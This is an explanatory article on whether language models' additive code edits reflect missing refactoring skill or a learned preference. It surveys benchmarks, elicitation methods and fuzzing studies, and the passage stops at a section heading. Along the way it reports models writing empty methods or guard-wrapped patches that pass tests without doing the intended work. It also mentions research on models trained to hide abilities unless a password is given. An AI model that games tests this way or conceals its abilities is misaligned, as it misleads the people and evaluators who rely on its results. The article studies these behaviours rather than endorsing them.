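# Language models and refactoring: do additive code edits show a lack of ability or a learned preference?

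## Refactoring, additive edits, and how ability can be told apart from preference

Refactoring means changing the structure of a program's code without changing what the program does. A programmer might split a long function in two, combine several near-copies into one, or remove code that is no longer needed. This helps whoever next has to read and change the code. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) follows the software author Martin Fowler in describing refactorings as transformations that preserve behavior and improve structure and maintainability. Preserving behavior is the strict part of that definition, because the code must give the same observable results before and after the edit.

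Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write and repair a good deal of software. An *additive edit* adds code to solve a problem that removing or restructuring existing code would also solve. Models often make such edits, adding a condition, a wrapper or a fallback where a human developer would restructure or delete.

Models may leave old code in place because they lack the skill to restructure and delete it correctly, or because they have the skill but do something else by default. In the second case, different prompts or different training could change the habit. The two explanations are easy to confuse from the edit alone, because the old code is still there in both cases.

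### One function, two repairs

Developers keep a program's code in a *repository*, a folder of files together with the history of every change. A *patch* is a set of lines to add to and remove from those files. A *test suite* is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Developers usually check that a refactoring has preserved behavior by running the test suite, but this check is imperfect because the tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

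Suppose an online shop computes a customer's bill with this function, written in the programming language Python:

```python
def amount_due(total):
    offer_from = 50
    if total >= offer_from:   # spring offer: free delivery
        return total
    return total + 4
```

The code adds a delivery fee of 4 to orders below 50. Orders of 50 or more follow the indented path, or *branch*, and have no fee. After spring ends, someone reports that large orders still go out without the fee. In the shop's two tests, an order of 20 should come to 24 and an order of 80 should come to 84. The existing code fails the second test because it returns 80.

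The maintainer, the person responsible for the code, deletes the three lines that belonged to the offer:

```python
def amount_due(total):
    return total + 4
```

A model with the same report in front of it might write this instead:

```python
def amount_due(total, offer_active=False):
    if not offer_active:
        return total + 4
    offer_from = 50
    if total >= offer_from:   # spring offer: free delivery
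        return total
    return total + 4
```

The new setting `offer_active` is off unless other code turns it on, so every ordinary call exits the function at the first `return` and never reaches the old branch below it. Both repairs pass both tests.

The shop example is invented, but *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from real Python projects. The developer removed an obsolete assignment (a line that stores a value). A model working from the same report kept the assignment but moved it under an `else`, so that it runs only in some cases. Both patches pass the same tests, and the benchmark counts both as solutions. Ebrahimi and colleagues call a patch *Guard-and-Go* if it keeps the code the developer removed and adds a condition or bypass around it. Their broader term,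 *deletion avoidance*, refers to the tendency of model patches to keep code that the intended edit removes. They use it to describe patches and make no claim about motives.

Ebrahimi and colleagues measure the tendency by comparing each model's patch with the *developer patch*, the change that the human maintainers made. *Deletion recall* is the share of the lines deleted by the developer patch that the model's patch also deletes. In the shop example, the maintainer deleted three lines and the model deleted none of them, so deletion recall is zero even though the repair has a perfect test score. A zero doesn't establish an error, because Ebrahimi and colleagues use the developer patch as a reference and accept that other repairs can be valid. For example, a switch may be the better design if the shop runs its offer every spring.

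The maintainer's repair changes the bill for an order of 80, so strictly speaking it isn't a refactoring. Turning the model's version into the maintainer's version afterwards would be a refactoring, provided no other code ever switches `offer_active` on. In that sense an additive repair leaves a refactoring undone, and the tests don't detect this.

### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

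Whether the model could have deleted the branch is a question about its *capability*, which here means what it succeeds at when the task is clearly set and it has suitable information and tools. This definition leaves many questions open, and Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* works through most of them.

A single success or failure is weak evidence about a model's ability. A model that outputs random text will very occasionally produce the right patch, so demonstrating an ability requires reliable success over a range of requests. The same model can also succeed or fail depending on how the prompt words the request, how the software picks words from the model's predictions, and what *scaffold* surrounds the model, meaning the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit a repository. Harding and Sharadin treat all of these as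 background conditions, comparable to the lighting in a room where someone is trying to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries, because poor light can worsen that person's performance without reducing their skill.

Even reliable success can be misleading evidence of ability. If a model's training data included the shop's repository, with the later version that lacks the branch, the model might reproduce the deletion from memory. It would then score perfectly on that file but might fail on a new one.

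Their own proposal adapts an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. On their account, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at X. They use "trying" as shorthand for the condition about explanation and make no claims about a model's inner life.

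They also give a behavioral test for trying. The output should change when the request changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter to X. In the shop example, a model trying to make the right deletion should do something different if told that the offer continues with a threshold of 60, but should still make the deletion if told that the offer "is over" instead of "has ended".

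An evaluator following this account discards the outputs that were not attempts at X and scores the rest. This step matters a lot when X is deletion. The model's repair above, for example, responds to a report about a wrong bill. It is probably best explained as an attempt to correct the bill, which it does, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the model can delete a branch.

This account could make ability claims too hard to refute, since a defender can dismiss any failure as a non-attempt. Harding and Sharadin partly address this by requiring evaluators to decide in advance what counts as an attempt, and by warning against ability claims where the model attempts the task on only a narrow range of requests. They also discuss a model trained so effectively that it never attempts X under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people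 would say it had lost the ability. They therefore consider adding a requirement that some route to X be practically available to the model, which for a text model means that it has a real probability of producing the required text. On the amended account, a model's preference against deleting code would amount to an inability if no wording of the prompt could shift it.

### What a model tends to do

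*Disposition* is what a model tends to do by default when the request leaves the choice open. Researchers who measure such tendencies usually say "propensity". Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that it needs different mathematics from capability. The standard model of a test-taker's ability is

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(a(\theta-b)),$$

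where $\theta$ is the level of ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply the chance of success rises, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a tendency, both too little and too much can cause failure, so they multiply two such curves:

$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta)).$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when $\theta$ is between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor $A$ scales the peak to 1. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

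Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the formula on four tendencies unrelated to code (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and talking at length about subjects one knows nothing about), but it also fits deletion rather well. Let $\theta$ be the inclination to delete. A model with too little of it leaves the offer's branch in place, while one with too much also removes `return total + 4`, so the function returns nothing. The shop's two tests set the lower limit very low, because a patch can pass them without deleting any part of the offer. A third test that fails whenever the branch is still present would raise the lower limit, and the same model would start to fail with $\theta$ unchanged.

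Their experimental design also applies to refactoring. They wrote easy questions so that the answers would mostly reflect the tendency they were measuring, not a lack of ability. A hard refactoring across forty files is a poor test of whether a model prefers to delete code, because it could fail for lack of ability.

Much of a model's default behavior comes from *post-training*, which follows the initial text-prediction stage and uses examples or rewards to shape how the model responds to requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that one common form, in which developers reward the answers people prefer, changes how often a model tries to do something but, for most abilities, not how reliably it succeeds when it tries. Their example is harmful text, which post-trained models rarely produce but can still produce when given the right prompt. The same could be true of deleting code. If developers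 reward patches for passing tests, and both shop repairs pass, that reward doesn't favor the shorter one. People also tend to add rather than delete, so the text models learn from may already reflect this habit.

### Four reasons why the branch survives

A model may not delete code for at least four reasons. It may not have chosen deletion as the way to solve the problem. It may not have found the code to delete. It may have identified where the deletion should start but not where it should end. Or it may have done all of this correctly and still been unable to make the edit cleanly.

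We can tell these apart by supplying the missing information one piece at a time. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, gives the general method of comparing success on a task as it stands with success when the task's prerequisites are correctly filled in. For deletion, successive prompts can state the intent (remove the branch completely, with no guards or switches), then add the region (the function `amount_due`), then add the exact lines. CanItDelete, a benchmark by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses a series of this kind, in which each prompt keeps the earlier information and adds one piece.

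| Cause | Failed edits to expect | What should raise success | What a little training should do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model did not choose deletion | Old code intact behind a new condition | Stating the intent | Shift the default quickly, including on unlike tasks |
| It did not find the place | Edits elsewhere, or no edit | Naming the region | Little; better search tools should do more |
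| It did not know where the deletion ends | `offer_from = 50` left behind, or `return total + 4` gone as well | Giving the exact lines | Help only if the examples teach where to stop |
| It could not carry the edit out cleanly | Offer gone, unrelated text altered | None of the three | Little, unless the trouble is only the output format |

The types of failure matter as much as the success rate. An *incomplete deletion* leaves some of the target code in place, while an *over-deletion* removes the target along with code that should have stayed. If the only problem is a learned preference against deleting, training that encourages deletion should produce clean edits. If the model also lacks the ability to identify where a deletion should end, the same training should turn many incomplete deletions into over-deletions, and the success rate may barely change.

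The gain from each step in the table is hard to interpret because an edit succeeds only if the model gets all four parts right. Suppose a model chooses deletion 90% of the time, finds the place 90% of the time, gets the boundary right 60% of the time and executes cleanly 95% of the time, each independently of the others. Its success rate is about 46%. Stating the intent raises that to 51%, then naming the region raises it to 57%, and then giving the exact lines raises it to 95%. The model fails to choose deletion on one task in ten, but stating the intent gains only five points because the model gets the other three parts right on only about half of those tasks. If the intent were stated last, the gain would be nine or ten points. A small gain from an early prompt is therefore weak evidence that the failure it corrects is rare.

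The causes are also not fully independent. A cautious programmer who isn't sure what else depends on the offer may leave the old code in place behind a switch, and a model may do the same for a similar reason. What looks like a preference would then come from uncertainty about which code to remove, and specifying the exact lines would fix the problem without changing any preference. Specifying exact lines is also a more forceful instruction than "remove the branch", so part of any improvement could come from that added force.

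The intent prompt is also ambiguous. Recognizing that the branch is obsolete, and so can be deleted, is itself a skill. A prompt such as "remove the offer" conveys both what the user wants and that the branch is obsolete. If success jumps, the model was able to perform the deletion, but its earlier additive edit could have come from a preference for adding or from a failure to see that the code was obsolete. It therefore helps to compare requests that specify a refactoring with requests that leave the choice of refactoring open, as Thillen and colleagues do.

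### What a little training can reveal

*Elicitation* means using prompts, tools or a little training to bring out an ability that a model's default behavior does not show. Training is the most contentious of these methods, since it can also create an ability the model lacked. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if it takes explicit training. Harding and Sharadin are more lenient. They accept success after very little training, relative to the original training, as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability.

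How small is small enough? Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. Before the model trains on each example, one records how badly it predicts the correct answer. After training one measures how badly the finished model predicts new answers of the same kind, and adds up the differences:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right].$$

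Here $\ell_i$ is the prediction error on example $i$ when the model first sees it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average error of the finished model. Suppose the error is 6 bits on the first of ten deletion examples and 1 bit on each of the other nine, and the finished model's error is also 1 bit. The total is 6 − 1 = 5 bits, all from the first example. This suggests that the model only needed information about which of its existing behaviors to use. If the error fell slowly over thousands of examples, it would be more natural to conclude that training taught the model a new ability. *Bits That Count* reports that, for elicited abilities, a few bits in a single example can in many cases unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* gives similar evidence from experiments that recovered up to half of a performance gap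 by training as few as 10 to 100 of a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

A higher success rate after training doesn't by itself show whether a model lacked an ability or preferred not to use it. Donoway and colleagues point out that elicitation and teaching can start from the same score and both improve with more data, and that a model can make a quick early gain by learning the required answer format, without any new ability. A study that trains models to delete code therefore needs to report how much data it used and whether the gain reached tasks unlike the training examples. Broad gains from little data favor the preference explanation, while narrow gains from a lot of data favor the explanation that the model lacked the skill.

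### Why success and failure under instruction weigh differently

On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model has an ability if *some* set of background conditions brings out reliable success. So if a model correctly removes obsolete branches across many unfamiliar files when a prompt asks it to, it has the ability to do so, however rarely it does so unasked. But this success is evidence only of the ability to do the parts of the task that the prompt left to the model. If the prompt specifies the exact lines to delete, success shows that the model can remove marked code, but not that it could have found the code or decided that it should go.

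A model's failure shows that it lacks an ability only if it would fail under every set of conditions, and no experiment covers them all. The model might have succeeded with a different prompt, a scaffold with better search, or a few examples. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note that people have brought out models' latent abilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. They also trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. An evaluator without the password would see such a model fail consistently even though it has the ability.

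Failure to delete a branch is still some evidence that a model can't do it, though failure after one vague request is very weak evidence. If the model still leaves the branch in place after explicit instructions, the exact lines to delete, several phrasings of the request and a decent scaffold, it becomes doubtful that it could have deleted the code all along.

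## Small refactorings named in advance: SWE-Refactor and tests of equivalence

Small edits that the request names are a good first test of the ability. Xu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *SWE-Refactor*, collected 1,099 refactorings that human developers had made in 18 open-source Java projects, and asked nine language models to repeat them. A Java program consists of *classes*, which bundle data with the functions, called *methods*, that work on it.

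Each prompt contains a method, the class around it, information about which code calls it, and the name of the refactoring to perform. Because the prompt specifies the refactoring and where to apply it, a high score is evidence only that the model can decide where the edit begins and ends and carry it out cleanly.

### One transformation or two

Xu and colleagues call a refactoring *atomic* if it consists of a single transformation and *compound* if it combines several. The benchmark has 922 atomic tasks and 177 compound ones. An invented example shows the difference. This shop takes a discount off each item, adds up the prices and charges 4 for delivery:

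```java
class Checkout {
    int discount = 1;

    int amountDue(List<Integer> prices) {
        int total = 0;
        for (int price : prices) {
            total += price - discount;
        }
        return total + 4;
    }
}
```

*Extract Method* is an atomic refactoring that turns part of a method into a new method and puts a call in its place. Here a programmer applies it to the loop:

```java
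class Checkout {
    int discount = 1;

    int amountDue(List<Integer> prices) {
        return goodsTotal(prices) + 4;
    }

    int goodsTotal(List<Integer> prices) {
        int total = 0;
        for (int price : prices) {
            total += price - discount;
        }
        return total;
    }
}
```

The programmer had to pick a sensible block of lines, notice that the last line of the old method still uses `total`, and make the new method return it. The new method is in the same class, so it can still read `discount`, and `amountDue` can call it by its name alone.

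*Extract and Move Method* is compound. The programmer extracts the loop and also moves the new method to a different class, perhaps because other parts of the shop need it. Suppose the project already has a file called `PriceTools.java`:

```java
// Checkout.java
class Checkout {
    int discount = 1;

    int amountDue(List<Integer> prices) {
        return PriceTools.goodsTotal(prices, discount) + 4;
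    }
}

// PriceTools.java
public class PriceTools {
    public static int goodsTotal(List<Integer> prices, int discount) {
        int total = 0;
        for (int price : prices) {
            total += price - discount;
        }
        return total;
    }
}
```

The loop cannot access `discount` from its new class, so the call has to pass in the value. The call also has to name the new class. The word `static` lets `Checkout` use the method without creating a `PriceTools` object. `PriceTools.java` may need an extra line at the top to use lists. A mistake in any of these details will usually stop the program from *compiling*, or being translated into a form that can run.

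A model can also fail by extracting the loop but leaving the new method in `Checkout`. The program still compiles and computes every bill correctly, but the model has done only half of what the prompt asked for.

### How Xu and colleagues checked tasks and answers

Xu and colleagues found the refactorings with RefactoringMiner, a program that parses the code before and after a *commit* (a saved change in a project's history) and lists the refactorings it recognizes. They then used a related tool, PurityChecker, to discard commits that mixed a refactoring with other changes such as bug fixes. They compiled each project, ran its tests, and dropped every task in which no test executed the refactored code. They also dropped tasks in which the developer had moved a method into a newly created class, because a model could hardly guess what that class would be. Finally, they read 200 random tasks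 and judged all of them to be behavior-preserving refactorings with no unrelated changes.

A model's answer succeeds only if the project compiles and passes its tests with the new code in place, and RefactoringMiner finds the named refactoring in that code. The tests alone wouldn't be enough, because a model could pass them by changing nothing. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that preserving behavior isn't enough to count as refactoring in general, because an unchanged program may do that too.

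Many answers pass one check and fail the other. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave 537 answers that compiled and passed the tests, and 636 in which RefactoringMiner found the right refactoring. Only 438 met both conditions. So 99 answers passed the tests without performing the refactoring, and 198 performed it but broke the build or a test.

Xu and colleagues found that in one of their setups the model had written empty methods, which compiled and passed every test. They had kept only tasks where at least one test runs the refactored code, but a test can run a method without checking what it does.

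### Scores by model and by type

With a single prompt and a single answer, DeepSeek-V3 completed 41.6% of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini 39.9% and the older GPT-3.5 7.5%. Six smaller open models built for programming all scored 1.1% or less, but their scores are weak evidence about refactoring ability. Xu and colleagues read a sample of 50 answers from one of the six, CodeLlama-7B, and found that most ignored the output format in the prompt, so the scoring software couldn't parse them.

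The two best models had very similar profiles:

| Refactoring | What it does | Tasks | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract Method | Turns part of a method into a new one | 441 | 259 (59%) | 301 (68%) |
| Inline Method | Puts a method's code where the calls were and deletes the method | 71 | 53 (75%) | 50 (70%) |
| Move Method | Relocates a method to another class | 410 | 92 (22%) | 76 (19%) |
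| Extract and Move | Extracts a method into another class | 142 | 33 (23%) | 30 (21%) |
| Move and Rename | Relocates a method and renames it | 21 | 1 (5%) | 0 |
| Move and Inline | Relocates a method, then inlines it | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that compound refactorings are a main source of failure. They are, but the table suggests that these two models' difficulty comes mostly from moving code. The models did no better on a plain move, which is atomic, than on extracting and moving together. GPT-4o-mini's typical errors fit this reading. They included undefined variables, parameters of the wrong type, and attempts to move methods into nonexistent files, all of which are easier to make when the code has to work somewhere new.

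The prompt may have made plain moves even harder, because it includes an instruction that the refactored method should call the moved method in its new class. A model that follows this literally leaves a short forwarding method behind, while an ordinary move leaves nothing. If RefactoringMiner doesn't recognize that result as a move, the instruction caused some of the failures.

Thillen and colleagues mention in *CODETASTE* that GPT-5.1 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, reaches 75% on SWE-Refactor, and they treat this as a sign that small refactoring benchmarks quickly become obsolete. The figure is right but comes from a sample of 200 tasks, half of them with at most ten executable lines. Xu and colleagues gave the model access to the full repository, and it completed 151 of the tasks, or 75.5%. Thillen and colleagues also put the model's release two months after the benchmark, which fits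 the September 2025 date of *SWE-Refactor* (2025), the public record of the dataset's first version.

Codex completed 138 of 167 atomic tasks (82.6%) but only 13 of 33 compound ones (39.4%), a large gap that the average doesn't show. Because there were so few compound tasks, its true rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 56%.

For Codex, moving code can't be the whole explanation. The sample included 74 plain moves, and Codex failed 29 atomic tasks. Even if all 29 were moves, it completed 45 of the 74, or 61%, so combining two operations seems to add some difficulty of its own. Xu and colleagues report that in most failures the model performed only part of the requested refactoring or made a different change. They don't say these edits broke the program, and some may have been good code.

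All these scores may also partly reflect memorized answers, since the refactorings come from the public history of well-known projects, including 300 refactorings from Google's Guava library.

### Later scores, and what feedback changes

*RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the compound tasks. With one attempt per task, qwen3.6-flash completed 24% of the 177 tasks and minimax-m3 completed 29%. gpt-5-mini was tested on 75 tasks and completed 20%. On a separate set of 33 tasks, gpt-5-mini was shown the compiler's error messages and allowed to try again, and it completed 28 (85%).

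These results are preliminary. The two gpt-5-mini runs used different subsets, and for this experiment Ben Amor and colleagues list only compiling and detection by RefactoringMiner as conditions for success, not passing the tests. Two of the numbers are also inconsistent, because only 12% of gpt-5-mini's first attempts compiled but 20% passed, and an attempt must compile to pass. Still, the jump from about 20% to 85% is much too large for these problems to explain entirely.

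Xu and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4o-mini. One copy of the model wrote the code, and another reviewed it using a refactoring detector and a style checker, then sent back comments. Successes on Extract and Move rose from 33 to 115 of 142. Examples of similar refactorings, tested separately, raised the number only to 36. The reviewer's detector was the same kind of tool as the one that scored the answers (they give RefactoringMiner as an example), so the model was getting hints from something close to the grader.

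On Harding and Sharadin's account, an ability that appears only with feedback still counts as an ability. A compiler is as ordinary a background condition as good lighting, since human programmers use one all day. The model still has to work out the correction from a message such as "cannot find symbol", so the low single-attempt scores mostly reflect how rarely a model gets every cross-reference right without feedback. The detector's feedback gives more help, since it can show that the model hasn't yet done the operation named in the prompt.

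### A rewrite that passes its tests and still breaks

The scores so far rely on tests to show that behavior is unchanged. The shop's tests in the earlier example couldn't detect old code that a patch left in place, and tests can also miss a change in what the code does.

Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, describe a real case of Extract Method going wrong. It came from the automatic refactoring tool in IntelliJ IDEA, a popular Java editor, and no language model was involved. With the names changed and the code shortened, the original looks like this:

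```java
void report(boolean hasItems, Object[] items) {
    if (hasItems)
        System.out.println(items[0]);
    else
        System.out.println("ok");
}
```

It prints the first item if there are any and otherwise prints "ok". The tool extracted the body into a new method:

```java
void report(boolean hasItems, Object[] items) {
    show(hasItems, items[0]);
}

void show(boolean hasItems, Object first) {
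    if (hasItems)
        System.out.println(first);
    else
        System.out.println("ok");
}
```

Java evaluates a method's arguments before it enters the method, so the new version looks up the first item even when the list is empty, and crashes. The original first checks whether the list is empty and, if it is, skips the lookup.

Suppose the developers have two tests, one with `hasItems` true and one with it false, and both use a list with one item. Together the tests run every line of both versions, and both versions pass. Only a test with an empty list reveals the difference. According to Gheyi and colleagues, experienced IntelliJ developers didn't understand the bug report at first. They also cite Rachatasumrit and Kim, who found that many developers' test suites don't adequately exercise the methods and fields that a refactoring touches.

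Tests can also fail when behavior hasn't changed. *SemaDiff* (2026) explains that they often depend on structural details such as a method's name, which a harmless renaming changes. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), a model repeatedly refactored Java snippets for readability, and the researchers often couldn't run the original tests directly on the renamed and restructured code. After they dealt with this and reviewed the failures by hand, 58,419 of 59,489 test runs (98.2%) passed. This figure doesn't give the share of programs that still worked, since a broken program can pass most of its tests.

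### Running both versions on thousands of inputs

*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) measures how often models change what a program does when they refactor it. It uses *differential fuzzing*, which means running two programs on the same large set of automatically generated inputs and comparing their outputs.

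The programs came from three standard collections of Python exercises: all 164 short functions in HumanEval, 100 more from MBPP, and 100 complete programs from APPS. Six models were each asked to rewrite every program twice, once to make it faster and once to simplify it by removing redundancy. Both prompts included an instruction to return the code unchanged if the model couldn't make the change safely. That gave 364 × 6 × 2 = 4,368 rewrites.

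Random inputs are useless if the program was never meant to accept them. A function that expects a sorted list may do anything at all with an unsorted one. For each exercise, Dristi and Dwyer therefore reused a description of valid inputs from their own earlier work, in which GPT-4 had proposed the types and conditions and people had checked them. A fuzzer called Atheris then generated 2,000 valid inputs for each function and 1,000 for each complete program. If $C$ is the original, $C'$ the rewrite and $I$ the set of generated inputs, their measure is

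$$\text{Eq}(C,C')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C(i)=C'(i)\text{ for every } i\in I,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

One mismatch in 2,000 is enough to fail, so in the empty-list example the fuzzer would only need to generate an empty list once.

After removing rewrites that didn't compile or took too long, Dristi and Dwyer had 3,538 left, and 933 of them, about 26%, behaved differently from the original. The rates by model were:

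| Model | Rewrites that changed behavior |
| --- | --- |
| Codestral (22 billion parameters) | 35.1% |
| StarChat2 (15 billion) | 34.2% |
| CodeLlama (13 billion) | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder (32 billion) | 22.0% |
| Olmo-3 (32 billion) | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 18.6% |

Longer programs fared worse. The rate was 22% on HumanEval, 25% on MBPP and 32% on APPS.

Dristi and Dwyer then ran the exercises' own tests on the 933 faulty rewrites, and 202 (21.65%) passed every test. The number of tests made little difference. The share that passed was 21.7% on MBPP, which has 3 tests per exercise, and 22.4% on APPS, which has about 21. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests exercise the same paths through the code.

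The chance that a rewrite is faulty given that it passed the tests is much lower than 21.65%. If we assume that all 2,605 rewrites with no mismatch also pass the tests, 2,807 rewrites pass in total, and 202 of those, or about 7%, are faulty. For these exercises, passing the tests was therefore fairly good evidence of unchanged behavior, though well short of proof. We can't assume the 7% holds for SWE-Refactor, which has different code and tests and also checks the structure of the answer.

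The survey of test-driven approaches points out that a mismatch found by fuzzing refutes equivalence, but a finite run without one doesn't prove it. The true share of faulty rewrites could therefore be higher than 26%. Dristi and Dwyer's 74% success rate also counts any program the model returned unchanged, because they don't separate those cases from real refactorings.

The method also needs code that takes an input and returns an output, so it suits exercises better than, say, the part of a shop's software that communicates with a bank. For larger code, researchers sometimes use checks that don't run the program. *REFINE* (2026) used a set of these checks to compare features such as the names and parameters of public methods before and after a model's rewrite. The rewrites passed 81.8% to 90.0% of the time, depending on the model, but *REFINE* describes the checks as proxies that don't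 prove equivalence.

### Why another study found almost no errors

A few months earlier, in November 2025, *Code Refactoring with LLM* (Tapader, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model refactored Java with 99.99% correctness. The model was GPT-3.5, with some extra training on refactoring examples and ten examples in the prompt. The study covered five programming languages and usually found correctness above 93%. On SWE-Refactor, GPT-3.5 managed only 7.5%. Why do the two studies get such different results on the same kind of task?

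Part of the answer is how they scored the rewrites. They generated five for each prompt and computed Correct@k, which is 100% if at least $k$ of the five are correct and otherwise the number of correct rewrites divided by $k$. They then averaged the scores for $k$ from 1 to 5. If four of the five rewrites are correct, the score is 100% for $k$ = 1 to 4 and 80% for $k$ = 5, so the average is 96%. If three are correct, the average is 87%. A model that gets four in five rewrites right therefore scores close to perfect on this measure, although its error rate is about the same as GPT-4o's in the fuzzing study.

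The choice of programs probably matters more for the Java result. The generous counting can't explain that result, which requires nearly every rewrite to be right. Tapader and colleagues report zero spread in the length of the original programs, and every original Java program has 21 lines and 487 characters. They probably used one short program per language and rewrote it many times. If so, 99.99% means that the model could reliably rewrite one particular 21-line program.

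The figure also conflicts with the paper's own compile rate, which was 98.67% for Java rewrites in the same ten-example setting. A program that doesn't compile can't be correct, and a full Correct@5 score requires all five rewrites to be correct, so the score can't be as high as 99.99%.

They also checked behavior differently, by running rewrites in online compilers and ordinary programming software and having people review them. Those steps will catch crashes and obviously wrong results, but are much less likely to catch something like the empty-list bug, which appears only with a particular input that nobody may think to try.

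| | Xu and colleagues | Dristi and Dwyer | Tapader and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 1,099 changes in 18 Java projects | 364 Python exercises | Apparently one short program in each of five languages |
| Request | Perform a named refactoring | Simplify, or make faster | Make shorter, clearer and faster |
| Check on behavior | The project compiles and passes its tests | Same output on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs | Compilers, programming software, human review |
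| Check that a refactoring took place | RefactoringMiner | None | Measures of size and similarity, human review |
| Errors that can slip through | Changes on inputs that no test covers | Changes on inputs that the fuzzer didn't generate | Changes that a reviewer doesn't notice |

The fuzzing study deserves far more weight on whether refactorings preserve behavior, because it used many more programs and its check doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the input that goes wrong. But its models are now old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and none of the six could run its code or see an error message before answering. The 19% to 35% range is best read as the result for models of that generation in a single attempt without feedback.

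### Ability within a method or a file

Of the six refactorings in SWE-Refactor, Inline Method is the closest to deletion because it leaves the code with one fewer method. GPT-4o-mini completed 75% of the inlining tasks and 59% of the extraction tasks, while DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well on both. If models were bad at removing code, they should have had noticeable trouble with inlining. The comparison is imperfect because developers tend to inline very simple methods, and there were only 71 inlining tasks.

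GPT-4o's results under fuzzing suggest the same thing. When prompted to remove redundancy, it changed the behavior of 9% of the HumanEval functions, compared with 20% when prompted to improve speed. The rate was also lower for removing redundancy on MBPP (16% against 27%) and APPS (20% against 29%). Some of this difference may come from GPT-4o returning more programs unchanged when prompted to remove redundancy. Olmo-3 showed the opposite pattern, breaking more programs when simplifying than when optimizing in all three collections.

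When a capable model leaves an obsolete branch in a twenty-line function, it could probably have deleted the branch but may not have recognized that it was obsolete. Inlining doesn't test this recognition, because the prompt specifies which method to remove and the method's code is kept in place of the calls.

Models also seem able to recognize many faulty refactorings when asked to look for them. Gheyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a set of 226 small Java examples in which an editor's refactoring tool had introduced a bug, and it assessed 93.8% of them correctly. Because all 226 were faulty, the result doesn't show how often the model would call a correct refactoring faulty. In 185 of the examples, the refactored program didn't compile, which an ordinary compiler would have reported. In the other 41, the refactoring changed the program's behavior, as in the example with the empty list.

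Another option is to have other software carry out the refactoring. *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (2024) proposes detecting which refactorings a model has made and reapplying them to the original code with a conventional refactoring engine. This keeps the model's choice of refactorings but discards its unsafe changes. The proposal uses the engine in IntelliJ, the same product that produced the empty-list bug, so it reduces the risk without removing it.

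These error rates could also matter for the preference explanation. A rewrite by one of the models in the fuzzing study changed the code's behavior about one time in four. An added condition that leaves the old code alone has fewer ways to go wrong, at least within a single function. If developers reward a model in training for passing tests, and its rewrites fail more often than its additions, the reward will push it toward adding. A habit of adding could then begin as a response to limited skill and persist after the skill improves. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies compared the error rates of additive edits and rewrites on the same tasks.

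The evidence for ability also covers only fairly small refactorings. Even the compound tasks involve one method and usually one other file. On *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of much larger refactorings, the best of six models completed 41.2% of the tasks.

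## Refactoring across many files: SWE-Bench ProMax, SWE Atlas and whole-repository migration

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, scored 41.2% on *SWE-Bench ProMax*. The benchmark has 170 tasks from 70 open-source projects in seven programming languages. The average developer patch changes 11.5 source files and about 262 lines of code. The largest patch, in NASA's F Prime flight software, changes 244 files, including tests.

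Each task comes from a commit made after January 2025 whose message contained "refactor" but not "bug fix". Experts, with help from language models, rewrote the task description to state which components should change, what the result should look like and what behavior must stay the same. They also removed tests that checked unstated requirements or incidental details of the developer's solution. An attempt succeeds if every remaining test passes. As in SWE-Refactor, the prompt specifies the refactoring, but here the model has to find most of the affected code itself.

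Many of the tasks aren't pure refactorings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, labeled 43.5% of all the tasks as including a new feature and 41.2% as including a bug fix. One task, for example, adds hours to the project charts of PlantUML, a diagram tool that could previously schedule only in whole days. A model could restructure that code well and still fail because it got the new feature wrong. The scores therefore measure skill at large code changes in general, and only partly skill at refactoring.

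### Changes that don't reach every file

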